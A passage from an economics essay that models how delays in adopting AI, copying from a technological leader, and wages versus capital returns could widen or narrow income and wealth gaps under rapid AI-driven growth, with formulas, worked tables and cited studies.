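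Poorer countries see machine costs fall just as fast, but their workers are cheaper. Suppose a machine can do work that costs an employer $60,000 a year in a rich country and $6,000 in a poor one, and that the machine's cost halves every three years. The rich employer switches when the machine costs $60,000. The poor employer waits until it costs $6,000, which takes another 3.3 halvings, or ten years. In general,

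D = h · log2(R),

where D is the delay in years, h is the time in which machine costs halve, and R is how many times higher the ratio of machine cost to labor cost is in the poorer country. Expensive loans, tariffs, unreliable electricity and a lack of engineers all raise R further. If they double the cost of the machine in the example, the delay becomes 13 years.

The labor cost in this formula is the cost of getting a given amount of work done, which differs less between countries than wages do. Latham-Proença points out that an accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but also processes fewer accounts a year.

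Faster technical progress shortens the delay. If machine costs halved every 18 months, the poor employer in the example would switch five years after the rich one instead of ten.

### Why the ratio widens and then stops

Let b(t) be the number of percentage points that AI adds to annual growth t years after the takeoff begins in the richest economies. Latham-Proença compares two paths for the same developing economy, one that gets this boost immediately and one that gets it D years late. Starting income and ordinary growth are the same on both paths and cancel out, which leaves

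ln(relative gap) = ∫ b(s) ds, from s = t − D to s = t.

The logarithm of the ratio is the boost summed over the last D years, so the ratio grows as long as the current boost is larger than the boost D years ago. If the boost rises for T years and then stays at B, the delayed path receives the full B from year T + D onward. Both paths then grow equally fast, and the ratio stays at e^(B·D).

In the calculator's central case, the takeoff lasts 15 years and raises growth in the rich economies from 2% to 18% a year, so B is 16 percentage points. With a delay of ten years, B·D = 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, and e^1.6 is about 5. The model's equations give this path:

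| Year | Boost without delay (points) | Boost with delay (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 16 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 16 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| 25 and later | 16 | 16 | 5.0 |

Much of the widening comes after year 15, when growth in the rich economies has already stopped accelerating.

The calculator starts developing countries at an income of $4,200 per person and ordinary growth of 2.5% a year. After 25 years, income is about $108,000 without the delay and $22,000 with it, so even the delayed economy has about five times its starting income. The relative gap then stays at a factor of about 5, but the absolute gap of $86,000 keeps doubling roughly every four years.

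If machines take over only part of the work, the final boost is smaller. Latham-Proença adds 5 percentage points for depreciation to the growth rate, then assumes that the sum is multiplied by about 1.13 for each additional 10% of today's human tasks that machines take over. This assumption is a convenient shortcut that the task model does not imply. If machines take over 75% of today's human tasks, growth reaches 12.1% and the ratio levels off at about 2.7. If they take over 50%, growth reaches 7.7% and the ratio levels off at about 1.8. The length of the delay matters just as much, because it multiplies the boost in the exponent. With full automation, a five-year delay gives a ratio of 2.2 and a 20-year delay gives almost 25.

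These ratios compare a developing economy with itself. The gap between rich and poor countries also depends on their starting incomes and how fast they would have grown anyway. With the calculator's settings, a country that starts with 1/10 of the rich economies' income would have about 1/44 of their income after 25 years.

Nothing in the model closes the gap once it has opened, and the gap has no ceiling if growth keeps accelerating. If the boost rose by one percentage point every year forever, a ten-year delay would eventually widen the ratio by about 10% every year.

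### Where the numbers come from

The growth rate of 18% comes from a numerical scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their fully automated economy, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, and people reinvest 56% of that, or 28 cents. Replacing worn-out machines takes 10 cents, and the remaining 18 cents buys new ones, so the economy grows by 18% a year. Latham-Proença uses the figure as a published benchmark, not a forecast. His 15-year takeoff allows a few years for AI to transform research and software, and roughly another decade for power plants, factories and regulation.

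There is better empirical evidence for the delay. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri traced 25 major technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, across 139 countries and two centuries. They fitted a curve of the same shape to each country's use of each technology. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country used it less intensively after it arrived.

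The estimated lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country has shrunk over time. It averaged 42 years across technologies, but was 130 years for spinning machines and six for the internet. The lag fell faster outside the West. According to fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years after Western ones, while one invented in 1983 reached them about three years after.

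Meanwhile, the gap in intensity of use widened. The same trends imply that non-Western countries used technologies from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and technologies from 1983 only about 24% as intensively. However, individual technologies do not follow this trend closely. The average for all countries in the sample was 27% of the Western level for cars, but 55% for personal computers and 47% for the internet. The gap may have stopped widening with digital technologies, although the countries with usable data differ by technology.

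Latham-Proença needs the delay relative to rich countries, so he compares early and late adopters instead of counting from the invention. Late adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after early adopters, and cellphones about eight years after. He adds a few years because poor countries also use new technologies less, and settles on a ten-year delay, though he also considers 15 or 20 years realistic.

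### The first Great Divergence

Historians call the widening of world incomes after the Industrial Revolution the Great Divergence. Britain's output per person was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today. The older figure is uncertain because Mali has no direct estimates from before 1950, so historians use West African ones. Comin and Mestieri report that average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. They attribute about 75% of this widening to differences in how technology spread. The late arrival of technologies explains a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use of them explains the divergence in the twentieth.

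By the formula e^(B·D), even slow growth could produce such gaps if the delay is long enough. In Comin and Mestieri's calibration, the Industrial Revolution raised growth at the technological frontier from about 0.2% to 2% a year. With that 1.8-point boost, a delay of about 90 years widens the ratio fivefold, as much as it widened between Britain and Mali. In the central AI case, a ten-year delay has the same effect.

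Mali did not follow Britain's path 90 years later, though. If it had, it would have grown as fast as Britain for the past century, and the ratio would have stopped widening long ago. In many countries, the technologies of the Industrial Revolution arrived but never spread through the whole economy. This is a serious problem for a model in which every country eventually completes the same S-curve.

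Suppose machines take over all human tasks in the rich economies but only 75% of them in a poor one. The rich economies then grow at 18% and the poor one at 12.1%, so the ratio between them doubles about every 12 years without limit. Latham-Proença acknowledges that no value of D can reproduce such a permanent shortfall, and that the few extra years he adds for low intensity of use are only an approximation. Whether inequality stays bounded in his model therefore depends less on the length of the delay than on whether followers eventually get the full boost.

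Some countries have caught up. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2026) describes the last 25 years as a "great convergence", in which the richest nations grew more slowly than many developing ones. But many of the countries that caught up did so by exporting goods made with cheap labor, and automation may close that route.

### Who uses AI today

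The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, but does not consider AI that could do everything people can. It cites estimates that middle-income economies accounted for 50% of global AI use in 2024 and low-income economies for less than 1%, partly because they lack electricity. The United States had about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI in May 2025, according to a dataset that covers only 10 to 20% of the total.

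According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the global North used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the South. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reported that this gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025. When two groups follow the same S-curve a fixed number of years apart, the gap between their shares first widens and then narrows, so the increase does not show that poor countries are more years behind than before.

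A country can also lead in building AI without leading in its use. The United States leads in AI infrastructure and frontier models, but Microsoft ranked it 24th in usage in the second half of 2025, with 28.3% of its working-age population using AI.

These shares are rough. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), the company scales up data from Windows devices to account for computer access and phone use. The shares also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day, so they reveal little about intensity of use, where Comin and Mestieri found the widening gap.

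Fan and Nguyen (2026) come closer to measuring it in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*. They calculated how concentrated the value of AI use is across occupations in different countries, based on data about the use of Anthropic's models. A score near 1 on their index means that a small group of professionals generates almost all of the value. Developing economies score close to 1, while high-income economies average 0.4 to 0.5, and in many countries the concentration is falling. Use broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. The data exclude people who use other companies' models, but a World Bank article is consistent with their findings. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that AI has left most workplaces in poorer countries untouched.

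### How the gap could stay small or close again

AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did. ChatGPT reached a million users within a week of its launch, and people need only a phone to use it. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an IMF paper on sub-Saharan Africa, notes that the region skipped landlines and went straight to mobile networks. It also reports that farmers who got advice from AI tools, some of which work by text message, raised their yields and incomes by more than 10%. AI could also shorten the delay for other technologies by replacing scarce experts, such as the engineers a chemical plant needs.

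If all this cut the delay to two years, the ratio in the central case would stop at about 1.4. But most of the growth in that case comes from machines that do physical work, which need factories, electricity and money. Latham-Proença argues that enormous returns would speed up adoption where firms lack only an incentive, but would do little where power, skills or foreign currency are missing, or where high-wage countries outbid others for a limited supply of machines. Schindler and colleagues find that such shortages already matter. They estimate that AI will raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by between 0.2% and 2.1% over the next decade, and only the upper figure assumes that countries remove the main barriers.

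AI may also raise growth rates by far less than 16 points. The Council of Economic Advisers lists studies that assume AI only partly replaces human labor. Their estimates of the gain in GDP, mostly over about ten years, range from roughly 1% to 45%. If the gain stops there and poor countries eventually get all of it, delay can widen the ratio by a factor of at most 1.45, even on the highest estimate, and the added gap closes once the followers catch up. The same could happen in Latham-Proença's model if machines take over only 75% of human tasks. The remaining human work would again make each additional machine less useful, so growth of 12.1% might not last, and a follower would still be getting its boost after the leader's had faded.

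The gap could also close while growth stays high, if followers started growing faster than the leader. Latham-Proença thinks this would require later growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free. In his model, growth comes from machines, which have owners and take time to pay for and ship. If AI mainly produces better designs and software, the case for followers catching up is stronger than in his model, though a country that copies a robot's design still has to build the robot.

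The delay would be expensive even if the gap later closed. In the central case, the ten-year delay costs developing countries other than China $1.25 quadrillion in income over 25 years, discounted at 4% a year. That is about $230,000 for each of the 5.4 billion people who live there now. Latham-Proença calls his central estimate "too fragile for a literal bet", but any large acceleration of growth would make a delay of several years very costly.

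## Copying from the leader

In Latham-Proença's model, a follower adopts new technology after a fixed delay, however far behind it is. But a follower that falls further behind has more left to copy, and if it then copies more, the relative gap can stop growing even when the leader is permanently better at research. This only works if copying is fast enough compared with the leader's growth, and AI forecasters disagree about how faster growth would affect copying.

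### Closing a share of the gap each year

The standard model of copying from the leader comes from Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). Better-educated American farmers tended to adopt new techniques earlier, and Nelson and Phelps suggested that education helps people tell promising ideas from unpromising ones. In their model, the best available technology improves at a steady rate, and each year people close a share of the gap between the technology they use and the best available. That share is fixed for a given level of education and is larger for people with more education.

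To apply this to a leader and a follower, suppose the leader's level x1 grows at rate g1, and the follower's own research would make x2 grow at rate g2. Copying also closes a share δ of the absolute gap each year. (This δ is a copying rate and has nothing to do with the δ in Jones's equation.) Then

dx2/dt = g2·x2 + δ·(x1 − x2).

Let s be the follower's level as a fraction of the leader's, x2/x1, and let g be the leader's growth rate minus the follower's own, g1 − g2. The fraction then changes at the rate

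ds/dt = δ − (δ + g)·s.

The ratio s rises when it is below δ/(δ + g) and falls when it is above, so it settles at that value. The relative gap, 1/s, therefore settles at 1 + g/δ. With δ = 0.10, the leader ends up at 1.2 times the follower's level if g = 0.02 and 6 times if g = 0.5.

The starting point does not affect the ratio in the long run. If the follower begins with a tenth of the leader's level and g is 0.02, the ratio falls from 10 to 1.6 after ten years and 1.3 after twenty. Without copying, the same difference in growth rates would make the ratio grow forever. Even with copying, the absolute gap grows at the leader's rate in the long run.

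The table shows where the gaps settle if the follower does no research of its own. Growth compounds continuously, so a rate of 2 means growing about 7.4-fold a year.

| Leader's growth rate | Copying rate δ | Relative gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 9.1 years |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 6 | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 0.10 | 21 | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 months |

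In the first three rows, faster growth shortens the time lag but increases the ratio between leader and follower. So a follower can be fewer years behind than before and still be weaker relative to the leader.

Nelson and Phelps also described a simpler model with a fixed delay, much like the one in the previous section. With a delay of 9.1 years, it also gives a ratio of 1.2 when the leader grows at a rate of 0.02. At a rate of 0.5, however, it gives about 95, while the model with a closing gap gives 6. Two centuries of slow growth would not show which model is right, even though their predictions differ widely for a fast-growing economy. Nelson and Phelps preferred the model with a closing gap because they found it unreasonable that people would wait equally long however profitable the unused techniques were.

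They also concluded that education is more valuable when technology advances faster. In the formula, a 1% increase in δ raises the follower's long-run level by 0.17% when g is 0.02 and by 0.83% when g is 0.5.

### When the leader's growth explodes

The ratio 1 + g/δ stays bounded as long as g does not outgrow δ. If the leader's growth rate g rises without limit while δ stays fixed, the ratio diverges.

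In the earlier example with φ = 2, the leader starts at 4, the follower starts at 1, and the leader reaches its singularity in year 5. If the follower also closes 10% of the gap each year, the ratio first falls from 4 to 3.4 in year 2. It then rises to 4.5 by year 4, compared with 16 without copying, and to 6.4 half a year later. It grows without limit as year 5 approaches.

Copying makes a much bigger difference if the acceleration stops. In one version of that example, each agent's growth rate stops rising once its level reaches 20, and the ratio settles at 3.3 million without copying. Copying brings the ratio back to 1, because the agents' own growth rates eventually become equal and g falls to zero. At δ = 0.10, most of the remaining gap closes within about three decades.

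### Too far behind to copy

One feature of Nelson and Phelps's model is hard to believe. A follower at 1% of the leader's level has a gap 99 times its own size, so with δ = 0.10, copying alone would make it grow by 990% a year. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a handbook chapter that appeared in 2005, compared this with a version in which distance makes copying harder:

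dx2/dt = g2·x2 + δ·x2·(1 − x2/x1).

Here copying adds at most δ to the follower's percentage growth, so a follower at 1% of the leader's level gains 9.9% a year from copying instead of 990%. The absolute gain from copying is largest when the follower is at half the leader's level. Copying may be limited in this way because advanced technology suits the country that developed it. For example, a machine that needs skilled technicians for repairs is of little use where they are scarce.

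If δ is greater than g, the follower still settles at a constant fraction of the leader's level, 1 − g/δ. With δ = 0.10 and g = 0.02, the leader's level is 1.25 times the follower's, almost the same as before. But if g is greater than δ, the fraction falls to zero. With δ still at 0.10 and g = 0.5, the ratio of leader to follower eventually doubles every 1.7 years, whereas in Nelson and Phelps's version it levels off at 6.

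Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 and found more support for the one in which distant followers fall further behind. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than that of the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, since the threshold was estimated from the same data, and Benhabib and Spiegel do not present it as a formal test. Countries with little schooling in 1960 also had other problems that could explain their slow growth.

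The threshold of schooling a country needs to keep up rises when the leader improves. By 1995 it had reached 1.95 years because Americans had more schooling, though only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. If AI raised the leader's growth rate by several percentage points, countries that could keep up before might no longer be able to, even if nothing about them had changed.

### Does copying speed up with growth?

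If δ rises in proportion to g, the relative gap is the same at any speed of growth, as in the first and last rows of the table. If δ stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in g raises the ratio from 1.2 to 21.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a project might do so by improving itself very quickly, and he doubted that AI systems with different designs could make much use of each other's improvements. Hanson expected improvements to come from many groups that trade with and copy each other, so that the whole economy would speed up together.

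So far, AI developers have found it fairly easy to use each other's improvements. As Forethought notes, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for reasoning. The graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. But these examples come from a time when humans did most of the research, and Yudkowsky's argument was about AI that improves itself.

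Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks followers would not keep up with the leader by copying. He argues that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at a human pace. If the leading country's technology advances 100 times as fast as usual, foreign engineers still need months to take a new product apart and learn how to build it, and by then it is probably obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because once AI systems do the research, no human employee knows the secrets and no human spy can join the team.

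Tom Davidson agrees that there would be less spying, but suspects that spies and hackers account for only a small part of diffusion. Companies reveal more by publishing results and selling products. He also points out that copying is a kind of research, with the advantage of starting from clues. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, he sees no reason it would speed up copying by less.

Kokotajlo answers that this assumes both sides have similar AI. German engineers without advanced AI would work no faster than today, and a developer six months behind in a rapid takeoff would have much weaker systems than the leader. Davidson replies that the Germans could rent American AI if several American companies competed for their business. He concedes that a single American company might forbid its customers from using its AI for copying, and Kokotajlo expects the leader to keep its best systems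 to itself in any case.

So a lot depends on whose AI does the copying. Suppose the follower has to use its own, and copying speeds up with the follower's capability in the same way as research does. In the φ = 2 example, this gives

dx2/dt = a·x2² + k·x2·(x1 − x2),

where k is the efficiency of copying. The leader's percentage growth rate then exceeds the follower's by (a − k)·(x1 − x2). If k is greater than a, the follower catches up in relative terms throughout the explosion. If k is smaller, the ratio diverges. With a = 0.05, the ratio in year 4 is 1.6 for k = 0.1, 7.7 for k = 0.025 and 16 without copying.

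In this model, k is greater than a if a follower at half the leader's level gains more from copying than from its own research. Davidson's point about clues is a reason to expect k to be greater, while Kokotajlo's point about leaks is a reason to expect k to fall just when the leader's AI takes over the research. Neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo has data on an AI that does its own research, and whether k exceeds a may differ by product. Followers can buy a robot and take it apart for clues, but they can't do that with a training method that never leaves the data center.

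Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much time followers would have. Davidson thinks that if AI software levels off while factories still need many years to expand, followers could get roughly equal AI and catch up during the slower industrial phase. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial phases to overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the useful part of world output by the time its rivals had comparable systems.

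### What it would take to block copying

The leading country could try to lower δ. In Nelson and Phelps's model, halving δ from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the ratio from 1.2 to 1.4 when g is 0.02, but from 6 to 11 when g is 0.5. Secrecy therefore helps a fast-growing leader more than a slow-growing one.

Preventing copying would also be difficult. According to Forethought, the leader would have to guard against spies and hackers and be careful even about what it announces. It would also need to restrict online access to its AI, because foreign developers can train their own models on its outputs. Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop other countries from obtaining even one chip, phone or robot to disassemble.

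The leader's own companies may be the strongest obstacle. Advanced AI provides abundant cognitive work, which is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by using its systems to teach German workers to build robots in German factories. If several companies compete for such deals, the German firms may even keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where the next generation could be built too. Kokotajlo accepts that the leader would sell abroad, but notes that European colonizers built many factories and railroads in their colonies without putting them on an equal footing.

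To block such sales, the government would have to forbid deals that make its own country richer, and it might lose business to Chinese competitors. Davidson sees two ways such a ban could happen. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI might aim to outgrow the world, or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on AI chips to AI itself to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also leaves open a cheaper option, in which companies instruct their AI systems not to help foreign customers copy new technology.

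Copying cannot be completely free even without such efforts. Benhabib and Spiegel ask why anyone would pay for research if they could wait and get the results for nothing, and answer that imitation must have some costs, or innovation some advantages, for the leader to keep innovating. If AI made copying nearly free, a leading company might invest less in research, which would narrow the gap by slowing the leader down.

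### How far behind are AI developers?

The best-documented followers are the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best of these models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had previously estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

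Followers are further behind in some areas. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities for October 2026 and one of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

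Public benchmarks may make the followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some outside companies that host open models run degraded versions of them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing software exploits. The article suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the difference. If so, copying transfers some abilities better than others.

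These studies measure how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's open model, not how long open models will need to reach today's frontier. The two lags are equal only if the lag stays constant. In a chart from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a broad index of AI performance in June 2026, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60, and the chart doesn't measure how long open models will need to reach that score. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models that developers use internally.

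Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, examined a larger group of followers, with 422 models from 59 organizations. They used ratings from LM Arena, where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's rating lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth-ranked model shrank by 66%.

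When more developers enter, the tenth-best model gets closer to the best one even if no existing developer gains on the leader. Raman and colleagues therefore also followed 12 developers over time. If a developer was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category such as coding or creative writing, its next model improved by 4.8 points more in that category. The result held after they checked for measurement noise. It is consistent with copying, but developers may also work harder on their weaknesses. The 4.8-point figure is also per model release, not per year.

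### Months, points and ratios

A constant time lag produces a constant ratio of capability only while growth is exponential. A four-month lead means a ratio of 1.26 if capability doubles every year, but 16 if it doubles every month.

The ratio between leader and follower can widen even as the lag shrinks. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5. If AI's growth rate rose by more than about 45% between the two measurements, the ratio widened.

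A lead in benchmark points doesn't show how many times more capable the leader is. LM Arena's ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, so only the differences between them are meaningful. A model rated 1,500 is not 1.5 times as good as one rated 1,000, because adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce that ratio to 1.25 without changing any predictions about votes. On the usual Elo scale, a 200-point lead means odds of about 3.2 to 1 that a person will prefer the leader's answer. If the lead shrinks by 53%, the odds fall to about 1.7 to 1. But these odds only measure people's preferences between answers, and the leader's advantage in AI research, for example, could grow at the same time.

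Epoch's index has the same limitation. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, an 8-point lead makes researchers about twice as productive. At 15% per point, it would make them about three times as productive.

### How much of the follower's progress is copied?

An accurate lag is not enough to determine the copying rate. Two developers with no contact would stay four months apart if they progressed at the same rate and one started four months later. Suppose the follower does copy, and AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, so a four-month lead means a ratio of 1.44. The formula 1 + g/δ then implies that the follower closes about 21% of the gap each month if it does no research of its own, or about 10% if its own research provides half of its growth.

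Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper about international agreements to pause AI development, separates the two by asking what would happen if the leader stopped. The follower's own research would continue, but there would be less and less left to copy. If G is the gap when the leader halts and a is the constant speed of the follower's own research, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + δ·G/a)/δ.

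If the leader halts, a follower that is six months behind and copies nothing would catch up in six months. If a follower with the same lag needs 12 months, copying must have provided about 80% of its progress before the halt. In Gan's full calibration, in which research accelerates, this share is 81% and the copying rate is 10.6% of the gap per month.

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not measurements, and Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The project's range for the lag is 4 to 8 months. As the lag increases across that range, with the catch-up time still at 12 months, the share of progress that comes from copying falls from 94% to 58%, and the copying rate given by the simple formula falls from about 24% to 7% a month. Gan also keeps δ constant while AI makes research ten times as productive, which assumes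 an answer to a question on which Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree.

The 10.6% also cannot be used in the formula for the relative gap. Gan measures capability on an index that is 0 when AI automates machine learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the leader is at 0, the follower is at −0.058, so their ratio is meaningless.

In Gan's model, a pause can shorten the time a follower would need to catch up, even though the absolute gap on the index stays the same. This happens if both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, because a follower that secretly resumed research would have more computing power for it. Catching up would take 12 months if the follower resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A leader that slows down instead of pausing faces a similar problem. If it advances more slowly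 than the follower could through its own research, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

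## Wages and diminishing returns to capital

A follower with worse technology can catch up by copying the leader's, while one who merely owns less can catch up by saving from wages, which most people can earn however little they own. If two people earn the same wage and save the same share of their income, the poorer one's wealth grows by a larger percentage each year. *Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals* (Stiglitz, 1969) showed that in a standard model of economic growth this eventually makes them equally rich.

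The result depends on people earning wages and on capital becoming less profitable as it accumulates. Machines that could do every job might end both.

### Why equal savers end up equally rich

Suppose two people each earn $50,000 a year in wages and a 5% return on their capital, and save 20% of their income. Each year 3% of all capital wears out. The leader owns $900,000 and the follower $100,000.

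The leader has an income of $95,000 and saves $19,000 of it, but $27,000 of her capital wears out, so her fortune shrinks by $8,000. The follower has an income of $55,000 and saves $11,000 of it, while $3,000 of his capital wears out, so his fortune grows by $8,000, or 8%.

In general, a person's wealth x changes at the rate

dx/dt = s·(ω + r·x) − m·x,

where s is the saving rate, ω the wage, r the return on capital and m the share of capital that wears out each year. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, sω/x + s·r − m. Only sω/x differs between the two people. Both save $10,000 a year out of their wages, but that is 10% of the follower's fortune and 1.1% of the leader's.

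Subtracting one person's equation from the other's shows that the absolute gap changes at the rate s·r − m. Here that rate is 1% − 3%, so the gap shrinks by 2% a year. After 35 years the two own about $700,000 and $300,000, and after a century they own $554,000 and $446,000.

Diminishing returns are the reason s·r ends up below m. As long as people save more than wears out, capital accumulates, and each additional machine adds less than the one before. The return r falls until total saving only just replaces what wears out. Part of that saving comes from wages, so the part that comes from returns on capital can't cover all the wear by itself. The shortfall equals labor's share of income, which means that the absolute gap closes at the rate

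m × labor's share of income.

In the example, labor receives two thirds of all income, so the gap closes by two thirds of 3%, or 2%, a year. If labor's share were 10%, the gap would close by only 0.3% a year.

If technology also improves, wages and fortunes rise together. The ratio still tends to 1, though the absolute gap may grow.

The assumption of equal saving rates is essential. Bourguignon (1981), in *Pareto Superiority of Unegalitarian Equilibria in Stiglitz' Model of Wealth Distribution*, studied the case in which people save a larger share of their income as they get richer. A society with two unequal classes can then be stable, as can an equal one. Everyone may be better off in the unequal society, because the rich accumulate more capital, which raises wages.

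### A constant wage in a growing economy

If machines can do all the work, as in Latham-Proença's fully automated case, output is a constant A times capital K (the AK model), and r no longer falls as capital accumulates. People can still sell their labor, but only for a constant wage ω.

The equation for x is the same as before, except that s·r now stays above m. Writing g for the difference, we get

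dx/dt = g·x + sω.

The absolute gap, which used to shrink, now grows at rate g forever. The ratio behaves differently. If the two people start with x1 and x2, it tends to

(x1 + sω/g) / (x2 + sω/g).

The term sω/g is the capital a person would need today to match everything she will ever save from her wages. Wages therefore act like an equal gift of capital to both people at the start, which matters much more to the poorer one.

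In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, people save 56% of their income and capital grows by 18% a year. If the leader starts with capital of 10, the follower starts with 0.1, and both earn a wage of 0.2 a year, the wages each saves are equivalent to an extra 0.62 of starting capital. The long-run ratio of their capital is therefore 10.62/0.72, or about 15.

| Year | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
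|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 50 |
| 5 | 24 | 22 |
| 10 | 60 | 17 |
| 20 | 362 | 15 |

Nearly all the catching up happens in the first decade, while the wage is still large compared with the follower's capital. Without a wage, the ratio would have stayed at 100. The time lag is 15 years throughout.

Faster growth weakens the effect. If machines were productive enough for capital to grow by 50% a year, the gift would be worth only 0.22 and the ratio would settle at 32. Rising wages strengthen the effect, so if wages grew by 15% a year and capital by 18%, the ratio would settle at 3.6. If wages grew as fast as capital, the ratio would slowly return to 1. In a growing economy, then, equal savers become equally rich only if wages grow at least as fast as capital.

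### How easily machines replace workers

Whether wages keep pace depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2.

The elasticity also determines how relative incomes change as capital accumulates. With an elasticity of 2, doubling the number of machines per worker lowers each machine's earnings relative to wages by 29%, but because there are twice as many machines, their owners' total income rises by 41% relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, each machine's relative earnings fall by 75%, and the owners' total income falls by half relative to wages. Economists call capital and labor gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

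The table shows capital's share of income, starting from one third, if the elasticity stays constant and technology does not change.

| Elasticity | 10 times as much capital per worker | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 83% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to rise from generation to generation unless redistribution or a shock such as a large war interrupts it. His reason was that the rich save more and earn higher returns. But if their saving drives down the income from capital, incomes need not diverge. Piketty held that capital's share of income rises as capital accumulates, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1.

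Most economists disagreed. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel side with them about the past. They compare owners of capital to owners of oases in a desert. If the owners all dig new wells until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water than before but earn less from it.

The evidence they cite comes from several directions:

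- A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found robustly that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States.
- Among countries with the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have *lower* capital shares.
- Inventors have mostly tried to save labor. If machines could already stand in for workers, making the more abundant machines more efficient would have been worth more.
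- If capital could sustain growth by itself, each better machine could permanently raise the growth rate. Growth in the leading economies has instead been roughly steady for centuries.

Piketty's evidence was that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when they had relatively little capital. An elasticity of substitution below 1 would have raised that share. Trammell and Patel think other causes could explain the dip, such as the unusually heavy regulation of capital at the time. They also cite a paper by Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and capital's share moved in opposite directions once he left out housing and accounted for depreciation and changing prices.

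The case against Piketty's reading of history is strong, but all of this evidence comes from machines that needed people to run them. Capital's share has also risen recently, to as much as 44% in the American nonfarm business sector, compared with a historical range of 20 to 40% in developed countries. This rise doesn't prove that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, because capital's share can also rise when new machines take over tasks that only people could do before.

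### What full automation would change

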